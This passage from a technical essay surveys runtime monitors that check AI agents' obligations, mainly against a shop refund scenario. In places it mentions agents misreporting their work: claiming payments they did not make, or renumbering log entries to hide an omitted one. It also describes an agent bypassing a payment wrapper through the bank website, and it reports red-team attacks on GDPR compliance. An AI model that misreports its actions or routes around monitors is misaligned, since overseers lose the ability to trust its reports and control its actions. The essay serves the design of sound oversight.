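This gives six possible verdicts. The new monitor reports that both rules are still undecided, but that it will never find a violation of the rule about undamaged barrels and will never be able to confirm compliance with the radiation rule. The rover could respond by taking another picture. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would give the same verdict.

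The second step discards useful information. A camera that can't distinguish a cut from a stain can still detect a mark on the barrel. In the same way, suppose Ana is owed two 80-euro refunds, R17 and R19, and the bank's records don't include refund numbers. After one payment, one refund is paid and the other isn't, so the group is neither true nor false and the monitor gets no information from the payment. Matching each payment to one refund would at least show that one refund is still owed.

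The monitor can also use resources to tell facts apart, for example by switching on another sensor. Splitting a group of facts takes a certain amount of resources, and the monitor chooses which groups to split within a budget, according to how much the rule depends on the facts in them. In the example, telling cuts from stains takes 2 units and telling the types of radiation apart takes 3, so a budget of 3 allows only one of these at a time. A version that chose again every two steps did both in turn and found a violation that a fixed choice would have missed. It would also have missed the violation if it had made the two choices in the opposite order.

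In a larger test with 10,000 random rules and 100 random traces, the best way of weighting the facts reduced the share of "undefined" verdicts to 1.7 per cent, from 3.0 per cent when all facts were treated alike. The share of definite verdicts stayed at about 45 per cent, so the better weighting mostly kept questions open that would otherwise have become unanswerable.

### Monitoring on a budget

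An operator may also have to decide before the run what to observe. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives the example of a smart home with three rules: don't turn the temperature up, don't turn it down, and don't open a window while the air conditioning is on. Monitoring the air conditioning takes 5 units of resources and monitoring the window takes 1, but only 5 are available, so the operator can't monitor both.

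Criado's method scores each set of sensors by adding up the share of each rule's parts that the sensors can observe or infer. These parts are the action the rule requires or forbids and the conditions that start and end it. The air-conditioning sensor covers both temperature rules completely and two-thirds of the window rule, so its score is 8/3. The window sensor scores only 1/3.

Suppose someone turns the temperature up and then opens the window while the air conditioning is on. With the air-conditioning sensor, the monitor detects the first violation but not the second. With the cheaper window sensor, it detects neither, because it receives a record of the window opening but not of whether the air conditioning is on.

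Finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard, so an exact search would take too long for large problems. Criado uses a faster method that builds two sets, one sensor at a time, and keeps the better one. At each step, it adds the sensor that raises the score most to the first set, and the sensor that raises the score most per unit of cost to the second. The quality of the result is guaranteed because adding a sensor to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller part of that set. In simulations and benchmark tests, this method detected more violations and fulfilments than other fast methods, and slightly fewer than optimal methods that are too slow for practical use.

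The score can be misleading because it gives credit for observing parts of a rule that can't show on their own whether an obligation was met. A shop that monitored approvals and deadlines but not payments would score two-thirds on the refund rule, yet it couldn't determine whether the agent had met any obligation.

Criado's monitor allows for missing observations. It reports an obligation as fulfilled if it observes the required action while the obligation is in force. It reports a violation only if it has established that the obligation was in force and has expired, and it monitored for the action throughout that period without detecting it. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown. Criado proves that the monitor never reports a false violation or fulfilment as long as its observations are accurate, even if they are incomplete.

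### Agents without a shared clock

Suppose a fraud agent checks each of the shop's refunds, and a payment agent on a different machine sends the money. Their clocks may differ by more than the time between two events, so the timestamps don't always show which event came first. Even perfect timestamps wouldn't show what information the payment agent had when it sent the money.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses causal order instead of clock time. One event comes before another in this order if:

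- the same agent did both, in that order, or
- the first event sent a message and the second received it, or
- a chain of such steps connects them.

If no chain connects two events, neither comes before the other, whatever their timestamps.

To keep track of this order, each agent uses a vector clock, a list of how many events it knows about from every agent. It attaches the list to each message, along with the facts that the rules need. The receiver compares this list with its own and, wherever the sender's count for an agent is higher, copies the sender's information about that agent. The payment agent can therefore learn about a fraud check through a third agent, even if the fraud agent never sends it a message.

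Causal Past Logic (CPL) lets an agent check these facts before it makes a decision. In CPL, @Fraud refers to the latest event of the fraud agent that is visible to the agent making the check. The payment agent could use this condition, which adapts Bollig's main example:

> @Fraud.refund = refund ∧ @Fraud((status ≠ flagged ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)

The first part requires the latest visible fraud check to concern the same refund. Without this requirement, a clearance for R18 could allow payment of R17. The second part requires that the fraud agent has cleared the refund and, as far as the payment agent can tell, has not flagged it or started a new check since.

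In Bollig's version, one agent tests a software change, another checks its security, and a third decides whether to merge it into the main code. The tests pass at first and a later test fails, but the third agent decides before the message about the failure arrives. Based on the messages it has received, the condition for merging holds, so it merges the change. A monitor with a central log of messages, ordered by when they were sent, would have blocked the merge.

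If a fraud warning is still in transit when the payment agent pays, the central log shows that the shop paid a suspicious refund, while CPL shows that the payment agent had no way of knowing. This matters when deciding whether the agent was at fault.

Bollig proves that each agent's monitor gives the correct answer for the events visible to it, and has checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean. For the software example, monitoring took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. For a test rule with 16 conditions, the extra data per message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

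CPL can't directly express a time limit such as "within 48 hours". Storing the deadline in the approval event would bring back the problem of two clocks. Like a call-by-call filter, CPL also can't detect a refund that the payment agent omits, because an agent evaluates the condition only when it reaches a decision.

### Whose records to trust

The guarantees of these methods depend on accurate records. Basin and colleagues assume that no sender sends false messages, Criado assumes accurate observations, and CPL takes each agent's stored values as given. A carefully designed monitor reports "unknown" when a record is missing, which gives someone a reason to investigate, but a false record can lead it to report a wrong verdict without indicating any uncertainty.

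Records should come from the tool or institution that carries out an action, rather than from the agent's own account. A language model can write "I have refunded Ana" whether or not it has done so. It may have mistaken an error message for a confirmation, or described a planned payment as a completed one. An agent under pressure to meet its deadlines may also report a payment it hasn't made, because the report makes the obligation look fulfilled. The payment tool's result doesn't depend on the model's account.

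| Record | What it shows about R17 | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's statement | the agent claims to have paid | it may not have called the payment tool |
| the tool call | the agent requested a payment of 80 euros | the tool may have rejected the request |
| the tool's result | the payment software accepted the request | the bank may reject the transfer |
| the shop's bank record | 80 euros left the shop's account | the money may come back |
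| confirmation from the receiving bank | the money arrived | the account may not be Ana's |

The tool's result is enough evidence if the shop's rule requires only that a transfer start, but if the rule requires the money to arrive, only the last row is enough.

Records from institutions may cost more and arrive later. A shop that gets its bank statement the next morning couldn't use it to check at the deadline whether a refund was paid. It could base a first verdict on the tool's result and confirm it when the statement arrives, as long as the monitor labels the first verdict as provisional.

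The agent's statement is still useful as a claim to check. Suppose the payment tool normally returns a result within seconds. If the agent reports at hour 46 that it has paid Ana, and there is no matching result ten minutes later, the monitor can raise an alarm with almost two hours left to pay her. The program that recognises the claim in the agent's text can make mistakes, but these lead only to an unnecessary check or a missed warning and don't affect the verdict on the refund.

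The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the records, choose their timestamps or number them. Numbering reveals a missing event only if the sender counted that event. An agent that numbers its own payments could leave one out of the log and give its number to the next payment, and the log would appear complete.

Even with these precautions, a monitor can't verify everything. A bank can confirm that 80 euros reached an account, but if someone has changed the account details in Ana's customer record, the money may have gone to a thief. The log can show that someone approved R17 from the supervisor's account, but not that the supervisor was using it or looked at the case first. If a colleague gave Ana her refund in cash, there may be no record of it.

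Some obligations have no outside record because they concern how the agent reaches a decision. Suppose the shop requires its agent to consider a customer's circumstances before refusing a refund. The only direct evidence would be the agent's own account of its reasons. The shop could require the agent to open the customer's file first, which the file system would record, but the agent could open the file and ignore its contents.

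## From an operator's written requirement to a checkable rule

Operators usually start with a requirement in ordinary language. The shop's rule might begin as a line in a staff handbook: "refund approved customers promptly unless fraud is suspected". A new employee could follow this and ask a colleague when in doubt, but a monitor can only apply the rule as written, so someone first has to define terms such as "promptly" and "suspected".

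| Part of the rule | What the sentence leaves open | The shop's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | whose approval counts, and of what | a supervisor approves a particular refund |
| Required action | whether the money must leave or arrive, and whether instalments count | one payment of the full amount leaves the shop's account |
| Matching data | which payment settles which refund | refund number, customer and amount all match |
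| Clock | how long "promptly" is, and when it starts | 48 hours from the approval, weekends included |
| Exception | who must suspect fraud, and by when | the fraud team flags the refund before the agent pays |
| Fallback | what happens if the agent doesn't pay in time | the agent alerts a supervisor within an hour |

Taken literally, the handbook approves customers, not refunds, so a customer approved once would be entitled to every later refund as well.

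The exception needs the most thought. As with evidence of an outage, the fraud flag has to come from someone other than the agent. The sentence is also unclear about whether suspicion merely releases the agent from paying or forbids it to pay, and about what happens if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Suppose the shop gives the fraud team 72 hours to clear or reject a flagged refund, and gives the agent 24 hours to pay after a clearance.

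### A trigger that no log records

A supervisor's approval is a convenient trigger because it creates a record. Article 33 of the GDPR uses a less convenient trigger, the moment an organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach. The organisation must then report the breach to the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and a late report must give reasons for the delay.

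Suppose the shop's agent sends a spreadsheet of customers' addresses to the wrong person.

| Time | Event | Deadline if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | the agent sends the file | Thursday 09:00 |
| Monday 14:00 | the recipient's complaint reaches the shop's inbox | Thursday 14:00 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | an employee reads the complaint | Friday 10:00 |
| Tuesday 16:00 | the security team confirms what the file contained | Friday 16:00 |

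The log may contain all four events, but none of them is the event "the shop became aware". On Monday morning nobody knew. Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. By that test the shop probably became aware on Tuesday, but the hour is unclear. If an agent managing the inbox read the complaint at 14:01 on Monday, a lawyer would have to decide whether that made the shop aware.

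The shop can create the missing event by having a named person record when they reached that judgement. A monitor can then count 72 hours from that entry in the log. But the shop could postpone the deadline indefinitely by never making the entry, so it needs another rule whose trigger is already logged. For example, the rule could require someone to assess every complaint or security alert within 24 hours and record the result. The monitor would then report an ignored complaint as a missed assessment on Tuesday afternoon.

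### Writing the rule in SLEEC

The lawyers and fraud specialists who make these decisions seldom read temporal logic. SLEEC, the language behind the rules that SLEEC@run.time applies to robots, is much closer to English. Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, set out its grammar and its exact meaning. A specification declares events, which happen at a moment, and measures, which are values the agent can look up at any time. By convention, events begin with a capital letter and measures with a small one. The rules then use five keywords:

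- `when` gives the triggering event, with a condition on measures if needed.
- `then` gives the response, which can also be a ban, such as `not PayRefund`.
- `within` sets the time limit. A ban must have one, so that it can't disable an action forever.
- `otherwise` gives a fallback if the time limit passes.
- `unless` gives an exception, with or without a different response.

The shop's rule could read:

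```
Refund when RefundApproved
       then PayRefund within 48 hours
            otherwise {AlertSupervisor within 60 minutes}
       unless fraudSuspected then OpenReview within 4 hours
```

Without the curly brackets, the grammar also allows a reading in which the exception applies only to the fallback. Under that reading, the agent would have to pay a suspected fraudster within 48 hours, and the suspicion would count only if the agent missed that deadline.

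Even with the brackets, the rule doesn't match what the shop decided. The agent looks up the measures after `unless` when the rule is triggered, so if the fraud team flags Ana's refund 10 hours after the approval, the rule still requires payment by hour 48.

A rule with several exceptions in a row can be read in two ways. Suppose the rule continues with `unless accountClosed then RequestNewDetails`, and a customer has closed her bank account but nobody suspects fraud. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give priority to the outermost exception that applies, so the agent asks for new details. Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, uses the same reading as SLEEC@run.time, in which an exception counts only if every exception before it also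 holds. Under that reading, the agent has to pay into the closed account. Mirani notes that researchers use both ways of grouping exceptions.

SLEEC's events also carry no data. `PayRefund` has no place for a refund number, so a monitor built from this rule alone would accept Ben's 80 euros as settling Ana's refund. Mirani has the opposite limitation. Her extension of FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements, lets rules name a particular user or window, but every duty takes effect immediately, with no time limit. MFOTL has both data and deadlines, so the shop could use SLEEC to agree on timing and exceptions with its specialists, and then have a programmer write:

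> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◇[0,48] (paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ flagged(*r*, *c*, *a*))
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. flagged(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◇[0,72] (cleared(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ rejected(*r*, *c*, *a*))
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. cleared(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ◆approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◇[0,24] (paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ flagged(*r*, *c*, *a*))

The agent must pay each approved refund within 48 hours unless the fraud team flags it in that time. If the team flags a refund, it must decide within 72 hours whether to clear it. If it does, the agent must pay within 24 hours unless a new flag arrives. The alert to a supervisor needs a separate rule, triggered by the missed deadline. These formulas contain three subtle mistakes, which tests at the end of this section will expose.

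### Finding rules that clash

Suppose the fraud team wants a flag to block payment and adds a ban to the specification:

```
Pay  when RefundApproved then PayRefund within 48 hours
Hold when FraudFlagged then not PayRefund within 72 hours
```

If a supervisor approves a refund at hour 0 and the team flags it at hour 10, the agent must pay by hour 48 and may not pay before hour 82. Cutting the ban to 24 hours would let the agent pay from hour 34, but a flag at hour 30 would still block payment until hour 54. A ban of any length conflicts with the deadline if the flag comes just before it, so the shop has to decide which rule takes priority.

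One group of tools finds such clashes with a process algebra, a notation for systems that run side by side and interact through shared events. The tools translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, where an event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. The process for `Pay` allows at most 48 tocks before a payment, and the process for `Hold` blocks payments for 72 tocks. The program FDR then searches for a point where the combined processes allow neither the payment nor another tock. If it finds one, it outputs the sequence of events that leads there, such as an approval, ten tocks, a flag and 38 more tocks.

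According to Calinescu and colleagues, these tools compare rules in pairs, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC analyses the whole set. It translates the rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether a trace meeting given conditions exists. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, it checks for a trace that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If there is none, the other rules already imply the rule being tested.

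An example from Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, shows why the whole set matters. With refund events in place of their letters, the rules are:

```
when RefundApproved then CheckFraud within 5 hours
when CheckFraud then PayRefund within 5 hours
when RefundApproved then not PayRefund within 10 hours
```

The agent must check for fraud by hour 5 and therefore pay by hour 10, but the ban covers all ten hours. Comparing the rules two at a time can show that the last two sometimes clash, but all three must be checked together to show that every approval ends in a violation.

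LEGOS-SLEEC looks for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Refund example |
|---|---|
| vacuous conflict: triggering the rule always leads to a clash | the three rules above |
| situational conflict: it leads to a clash after certain events | a flag on a refund that is still unpaid |
| redundancy: other rules already imply the rule | "pay within 72 hours" next to "pay within 48 hours" |
| insufficiency: the rules allow a harm that someone has listed | the agent pays a flagged refund |
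| over-restrictiveness: the rules prevent something the system is for | no customer can ever get a refund |

If the tool finds no problem, it produces a proof that there is none (*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, 2024). The proof covers only these five questions, and the last two depend on people to list the harms and purposes.

Such problems are common in practice. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, to write rules for several systems. The 233 rules they wrote contained 40 problems, about one for every six rules. The participants found the tool's explanations, which listed every measure at every moment, overloaded. In a small test, all four participants resolved problems faster with a version that shows only the relevant measures than with the old version.

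### Language models as drafting aids

The checking tools treat event names as arbitrary symbols. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. A person would see the contradiction, but the tools don't detect it because nothing links the two event names. They would also accept rules that require `FreezeRefund` and `PayRefund` at the same moment.

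The RAINCOAT system asks a language model to suggest links between events, for example that two events can't happen together or that one always comes before the other. The model must justify each answer before giving it, which seemed to make its answers more consistent. In early trials, the model found too many links, and its confidence scores were nearly meaningless. A separate program therefore removes suggestions that contradict one another, and people review the rest before the checker uses them. In tests with non-technical participants, the process of writing, checking and repairing rules finished within three rounds.

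SLEEC-LLM uses a language model at a later stage to explain the sequences of tocks that FDR produces and to suggest repairs. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu tested it with two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology (*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, 2025). Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules with deliberate errors, once with the model and once without it.

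| Rules for | Help from the model | Rules repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care robot | no | 2 of 4 | ran out | 6 |
| forest drone | no | 2 of 4 | ran out | 8 |
| care robot | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| forest drone | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

The difference is large, but it rests on four sessions. Both groups used the model in their first session, so tiredness may have slowed the later sessions without it. More importantly, a repair counted as successful if the rules no longer conflicted. The model can suggest deleting one of two conflicting rules, which would meet that standard. The study therefore shows that a model can help people reach a consistent set of rules, but not that those rules are what they wanted. Neither study measured how well a model drafts a complete rule from an operator's prose.

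### Policies with obligations and waivers

Many companies already control software with policy languages such as Rego, Cedar and XACML. A program sends a request to a policy engine, which returns permit or deny. Like a call-by-call filter, the engine can block payment of a flagged refund but can't detect a refund that the agent forgets. In XACML, an "obligation" is a task attached to a permit-or-deny decision, such as writing a log entry when someone opens a file, and XACML doesn't track the task after the decision.

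*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents AgenticRei, a policy system that manages obligations after they arise, such as a duty to notify the head of security after a certain action. It can also represent waivers, called dispensations, and rules for which policy takes precedence when policies conflict. A logic engine outside the language model applies the policies to the agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents. The paper uses examples to argue that current production engines can't express such policies.

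A waiver is more flexible than an exception. The shop has to write an exception, such as "unless the fraud team flags the refund", into the rule in advance, but a supervisor could waive the 48-hour limit for one customer when something unforeseen happens. As with a rule change, the log should record who granted the waiver, when, and for which refunds, so that nobody can invent one after a missed deadline.

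*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a standard form for rules rather than a new logic. Each rule must include its source (such as a clause in a law), its class, the condition to test, where to test it and how to respond. The class is "hard" for rules the agent may never break, "soft" for rules it may break at a stated penalty, and "escalation" for cases that need a human decision. The system runs its tests before, during and after each action, and passes escalated cases to a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the action stays blocked.

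The form has no field for waivers. SARC ties every test to an action, so it could also miss a refund that was never issued. In a simulated purchasing task, SARC allowed no violations of hard rules as long as the conditions were exact. When Besanson added errors to the conditions and their enforcement, more violations got through as the error rate rose.

### Turning an agent's behaviour into typed events

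A formula such as paid(R17, Ana, 80) needs an event with a type and three values. Tool results are already close to this form. When the payment tool reports a transfer, a few lines of code can produce the event, provided they put values into a common format so that "80.00 EUR" matches 80. Free text takes more work because a program has to find the information in it, such as a refund number that appears only in a payment note or a customer's address that the agent discloses in a chat reply.

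*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor built around this step. C-Trace checks whether an agent complies with four GDPR principles as it talks to users and calls tools. The researchers reuse existing checking methods and regard the event model as their main contribution.

C-Trace records six types of event: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or date of birth, and with its purposes, such as support or marketing. A program finds the categories by looking for text patterns. The purposes come from a table that assigns a purpose to each tool, plus any purpose named in the request. Consent events can come only from the application's consent mechanism, so if a user writes that she agreed to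 marketing yesterday, C-Trace records this only as a user message.

Each principle becomes a condition on this trace:

| Principle | Condition | A violation in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | personal data may serve a purpose only after consent for that purpose, unless the operator has listed the purpose as a legitimate interest | the agent sends a marketing email without consent |
| Purpose limitation | every purpose must be on the operator's list | the agent exports an address to an unlisted analytics service |
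| Data minimisation | a tool call may contain only data that at least one of its purposes needs | the agent adds a date of birth to a customer lookup |
| Erasure | after an erasure event for a person, no event may disclose that person's identifier | the agent repeats the person's email address |

In temporal logic, the last condition is □(erasure(*s*) → □¬mentions(*s*)), for every person *s*. MonPoly could never finish confirming this condition, so Kahani and colleagues have it search for violations instead, using mentions(*s*) ∧ ◆erasure(*s*). The live monitor checks each event as it occurs, then allows it, blocks it, or removes data that the purpose doesn't need. It also keeps a full record for auditors.

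None of the conditions contains a deadline, and an agent that does nothing satisfies all four. The erasure condition, for instance, forbids the agent from mentioning the person again, but it doesn't check that anyone deletes the data without undue delay, which is what the GDPR requires.

Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy in Python for the live monitor, in Rego for outside auditors, and in MFOTL for MonPoly. The Python and MonPoly versions reported the same violations on all 400 test traces, and the Python and Rego versions did so on all 720 test traces used to compare them. Rego doesn't store earlier requests, but here it receives the whole trace as input, so it can still check conditions on history. A programming error in only one version would probably have caused a disagreement, but all three versions could still share a misreading of the law.

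The researchers then attacked four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline assistant, a medical-records agent and an agent that opens bank accounts. All used the model gpt-4o-mini with instructions not to refuse requests, so that the results would reflect the monitor rather than the model's caution. For each principle and each agent, there were 50 dialogues written with a language model's help and 50 that began with a prompt from a public collection of attacks, or 1,600 dialogues in total. The comparison included a filter that blocks fixed categories of sensitive data and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data. Neither keeps a history of the dialogue. For the shopping assistant, attacks from the public collections succeeded at these rates:

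| Defence | No consent | Unlisted purpose | Unnecessary data | Mention after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| fixed filter | 100% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| Presidio | 98% | 78% | 6% | 96% |
| C-Trace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two filters can detect a date of birth, but not whether the customer consented ten messages earlier. C-Trace stopped every violation for all four agents and blocked none of the harmless dialogues. The fixed filter blocked nearly all harmless requests to the banking agent, which needs sensitive data to do its job.

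These figures assume that C-Trace labels every event correctly. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that, under this assumption, it detects every violation by construction. To test the effect of labeling mistakes, they made the monitor overlook each data category with some probability. In a separate test, they added wrong categories to harmless events. The ranges below cover the four agents.

| Error rate | No consent: missed | Unlisted purpose: missed | Unnecessary data: missed | Mention after erasure: missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
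|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The errors affected only data categories, not purpose labels, so the zeros for unlisted purposes don't show that this check is robust. A tool assigned to the wrong purpose could cause misses in this check too. The errors were also random, whereas a real extractor might fail systematically, for example on every address in one language. Kahani and colleagues conclude that the monitor's reliability depends more on extraction than on the logic, and recommend blocking events when the labels are uncertain.

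C-Trace leaves out duties that apply to the organisation rather than to a single dialogue, such as assessing the impact of risky data processing, keeping records of processing, and reporting breaches. It therefore does not cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches or the one-month limit for answering access requests.

### A correct monitor for the wrong rule

Kahani and colleagues also gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. The model's judgments matched their own test for successful attacks in 100 per cent of the erasure cases but only 71 per cent of the consent cases. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. Checking the program against the formula cannot resolve that ambiguity.

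A machine-checked proof shows that a monitor's verdicts match the formula, but it can't show that the formula matches what the operator meant, because that meaning isn't written down in a form that a proof could use. Besanson warns that a condition that overlooks some harmful actions produces a system that is "auditable against the wrong specification".

One rule for a care robot requires it to call the emergency services within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case it may not call for four minutes. The exception was meant to respect people's wishes, but an unconscious person can't assent, so it delays help for those who need it most. Calinescu and colleagues report that the tool LEGOS-SLEEC detects this problem by comparing the rules with the robot's safety purpose, which someone has to state beforehand. They restrict the ban on calling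 to responsive people.

Operators can also test a rule on short example traces. Someone who knows what the shop wants, and preferably hasn't seen the formulas, writes down the right verdict for each trace, and the monitor then checks the same traces. Here are seven tests for the three MFOTL formulas above, with times in hours after the approval.

| Trace | What the shop wants | What the formulas report |
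|---|---|---|
| paid at 20 | no violation | no violation |
| never paid or flagged | miss at 48 | miss at 48 |
| flagged at 10, rejected at 40 | no violation | no violation |
| flagged at 10, cleared at 30, never paid | miss at 54 | miss at 54 |
| flagged 5 hours before the approval, cleared at 60, paid at 70 | no violation | miss at 48 |
| paid at 5, flagged at 10, cleared at 30 | no violation | miss at 54 |
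| flagged at 10, paid at 20, rejected at 40 | violation at 20 | no violation |

In the fifth trace, the formulas ignore a flag that was already there when the supervisor approved the refund. In the sixth, the clearance creates a duty to pay the customer a second time. In the last, the agent pays someone whom the fraud team then rejects, and nothing forbids it. To correct this, let held(*r*, *c*, *a*) stand for a flag that is still open, ¬(cleared(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ rejected(*r*, *c*, *a*)) S flagged(*r*, *c*, *a*). The formula for the fraud team stays as it is, and the others become:

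> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ¬held(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◇[0,48] (paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ flagged(*r*, *c*, *a*))
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. cleared(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ (¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) S approved(*r*, *c*, *a*)) → ◇[0,24] (paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ flagged(*r*, *c*, *a*))
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ¬held(*r*, *c*, *a*)

These give the right verdict on all seven traces. The most useful tests differ from an ordinary case in one detail, such as the order of two events, and are worth rerunning whenever someone edits the rule. If two people disagree about the right verdict on a trace, the handbook sentence was ambiguous, and the test has shown the shop this before a customer noticed.

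Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and none of these seven includes a refund that the fraud team flags again after clearing it. Under the corrected formulas, the team could keep flagging and clearing Ana's refund every few days, and she would never get her money, yet the monitor would never report a violation.

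## What a monitor can do about an obligation at risk

Suppose an early warning at hour 40 indicates that the agent will probably miss R17. A monitor that only reports can pass the warning on and later record any miss. An enforcer is a monitor that also intervenes, most often by blocking a tool call before it takes effect. Blocking works well against overpayments, but it can't issue the payment Ana is owed.

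### Why blocking can't secure a payment

1. A blocking monitor affects the agent only by refusing actions that the agent proposes.
2. It can therefore prevent a violation only if some proposed action would complete that violation, as a payment to the wrong person would.
3. The violation of R17 is complete when hour 48 passes without a full payment to Ana. No action by the agent completes it.
4. The monitor can't stop the clock, and refusing the agent's other actions doesn't create a payment.
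5. Blocking alone therefore can't ensure that the agent meets R17.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, prove a version of this for mechanisms that check each action just before it happens and shut the system down if the action would break the rule. The mechanism can prevent some actions but only observe others, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

- **After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.** The mechanism can enforce this by counting ticks and preventing logins.
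- **A delivery must follow every request within three time units.** After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, so the mechanism has to let it continue. The next event may be a fourth tick, which it can't prevent.

Both are safety properties, so a monitor can detect every violation. It can prevent every violation only if each one becomes final at an action the monitor can refuse.

A monitor could get around the argument by blocking the event that triggers the obligation, since a system that accepts no requests never has to deliver anything. Basin and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the mechanism never stop a run that complies. It would also be absurd for the shop to block its supervisors' approvals. But an agent can create duties for itself, for example by promising a customer a phone call within the hour, and blocking that promise is sensible if nobody is free to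 call.

### Blocking in VIGIL and AgenticRV

*VIGIL* shows what a blocking monitor can do with a full history. Before a tool call takes effect, it converts the earlier calls and the proposed one into a list of facts. It then uses a solver to check, for each rule, whether the facts and the rule can all be true together. If not, the solver identifies the call responsible and VIGIL blocks it. The operator's software can then stop the run, ask the user, or return to an earlier checkpoint and let the agent plan again.

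On 152 recorded agent runs, VIGIL detected 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. AgentSpec, which judges one proposed action at a time, detected 34 of the 72. VIGIL missed one violation because a script deleted a file without a separate tool call. One false alarm occurred because a language model left out the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk calendar changes. The solver took 0.27 seconds per run on average. The whole process took 4.38 seconds, mostly for translating the rules, but an operator could translate them once and store the result.

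VIGIL can express "a payment must follow every approval", but it evaluates such a rule only when the run ends, when no calls are left to block. It also supports a version of the rule with a limit, but the limit counts events instead of hours. In the refund trace, Ana's late payment is the fourth event after her approval. A limit of four events would accept the late payment, and a limit of three would run out at hour 47, an hour before the payment was due.

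A blocking monitor also has to be in the right place. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, presents AgenticRV, which connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent. He proves that it prevents every violation under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a point where the software can hold it back.
- The system handles one operation at a time, so each check uses the effects that have really been completed.
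- The monitor rejects every operation that would break the rule.
- If the monitor rejects an operation or fails, the operation doesn't go ahead.

A wrapper around the payment tool can hold a payment until the monitor decides, but a component that only receives a report after each step can't. If the agent can also log in to the bank's website, it can bypass the wrapper, however good the monitor is. When the agent delegates work to another company's agent, AgenticRV can hold the outgoing request, but it doesn't control what the other agent does with it.

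The proof assumes that a run with no effects complies, then shows that each permitted effect keeps it compliant. This suits a prohibition but not R17, because a run with no effects is what the shop wants to avoid.

Careless blocking can cause a missed deadline. Suppose the agent tries to pay R17 an hour before the approval, and the monitor blocks the attempt under a rule that the agent must never *request* an unapproved payment. The attempt stays in the history, so the rule is permanently violated. If the monitor blocks every call while a rule is violated, it will also block the correct payment after the approval. Ferrando recommends that the monitor decide only whether the current request is allowed, and keep past attempts in a separate record for auditors.

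### Holding back other work

A monitor can pressure an agent to meet an obligation by blocking its other actions. For example, from hour 40 the monitor could refuse every call that doesn't help to pay Ana, so the agent would have to pay her before doing anything else. VIGIL can express this with a rule that forbids one kind of event after a trigger until another event has occurred.

This has no effect on an agent that has crashed or is idle. It can also do harm:

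- Other customers wait, although their refunds have nothing to do with Ana's.
- If the list of permitted calls leaves out something the agent needs, such as looking up Ana's account, the agent can't pay and the hold never ends.
- If the bank is down, the agent can do no work until it recovers.
- If two refunds are overdue, each hold blocks the other payment unless the rule allows both.

In a shop with 1,000 refunds a day, even ten that get stuck for eight hours each could keep the agent on hold for much of the day. A narrower hold is more useful. The monitor could refuse only the call that closes Ana's case, or the one that ends the agent's session, until the agent has paid her or handed the refund to someone else. This prevents the agent from overlooking her refund when it is most likely to do so, with little delay for other customers.

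### Four ways to respond

| Response | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| remind the agent | an agent that is running, or a way to restart it | the agent ignores the reminder or makes the same mistake again |
| hand over to a person | someone available, with access and enough time | nobody answers |
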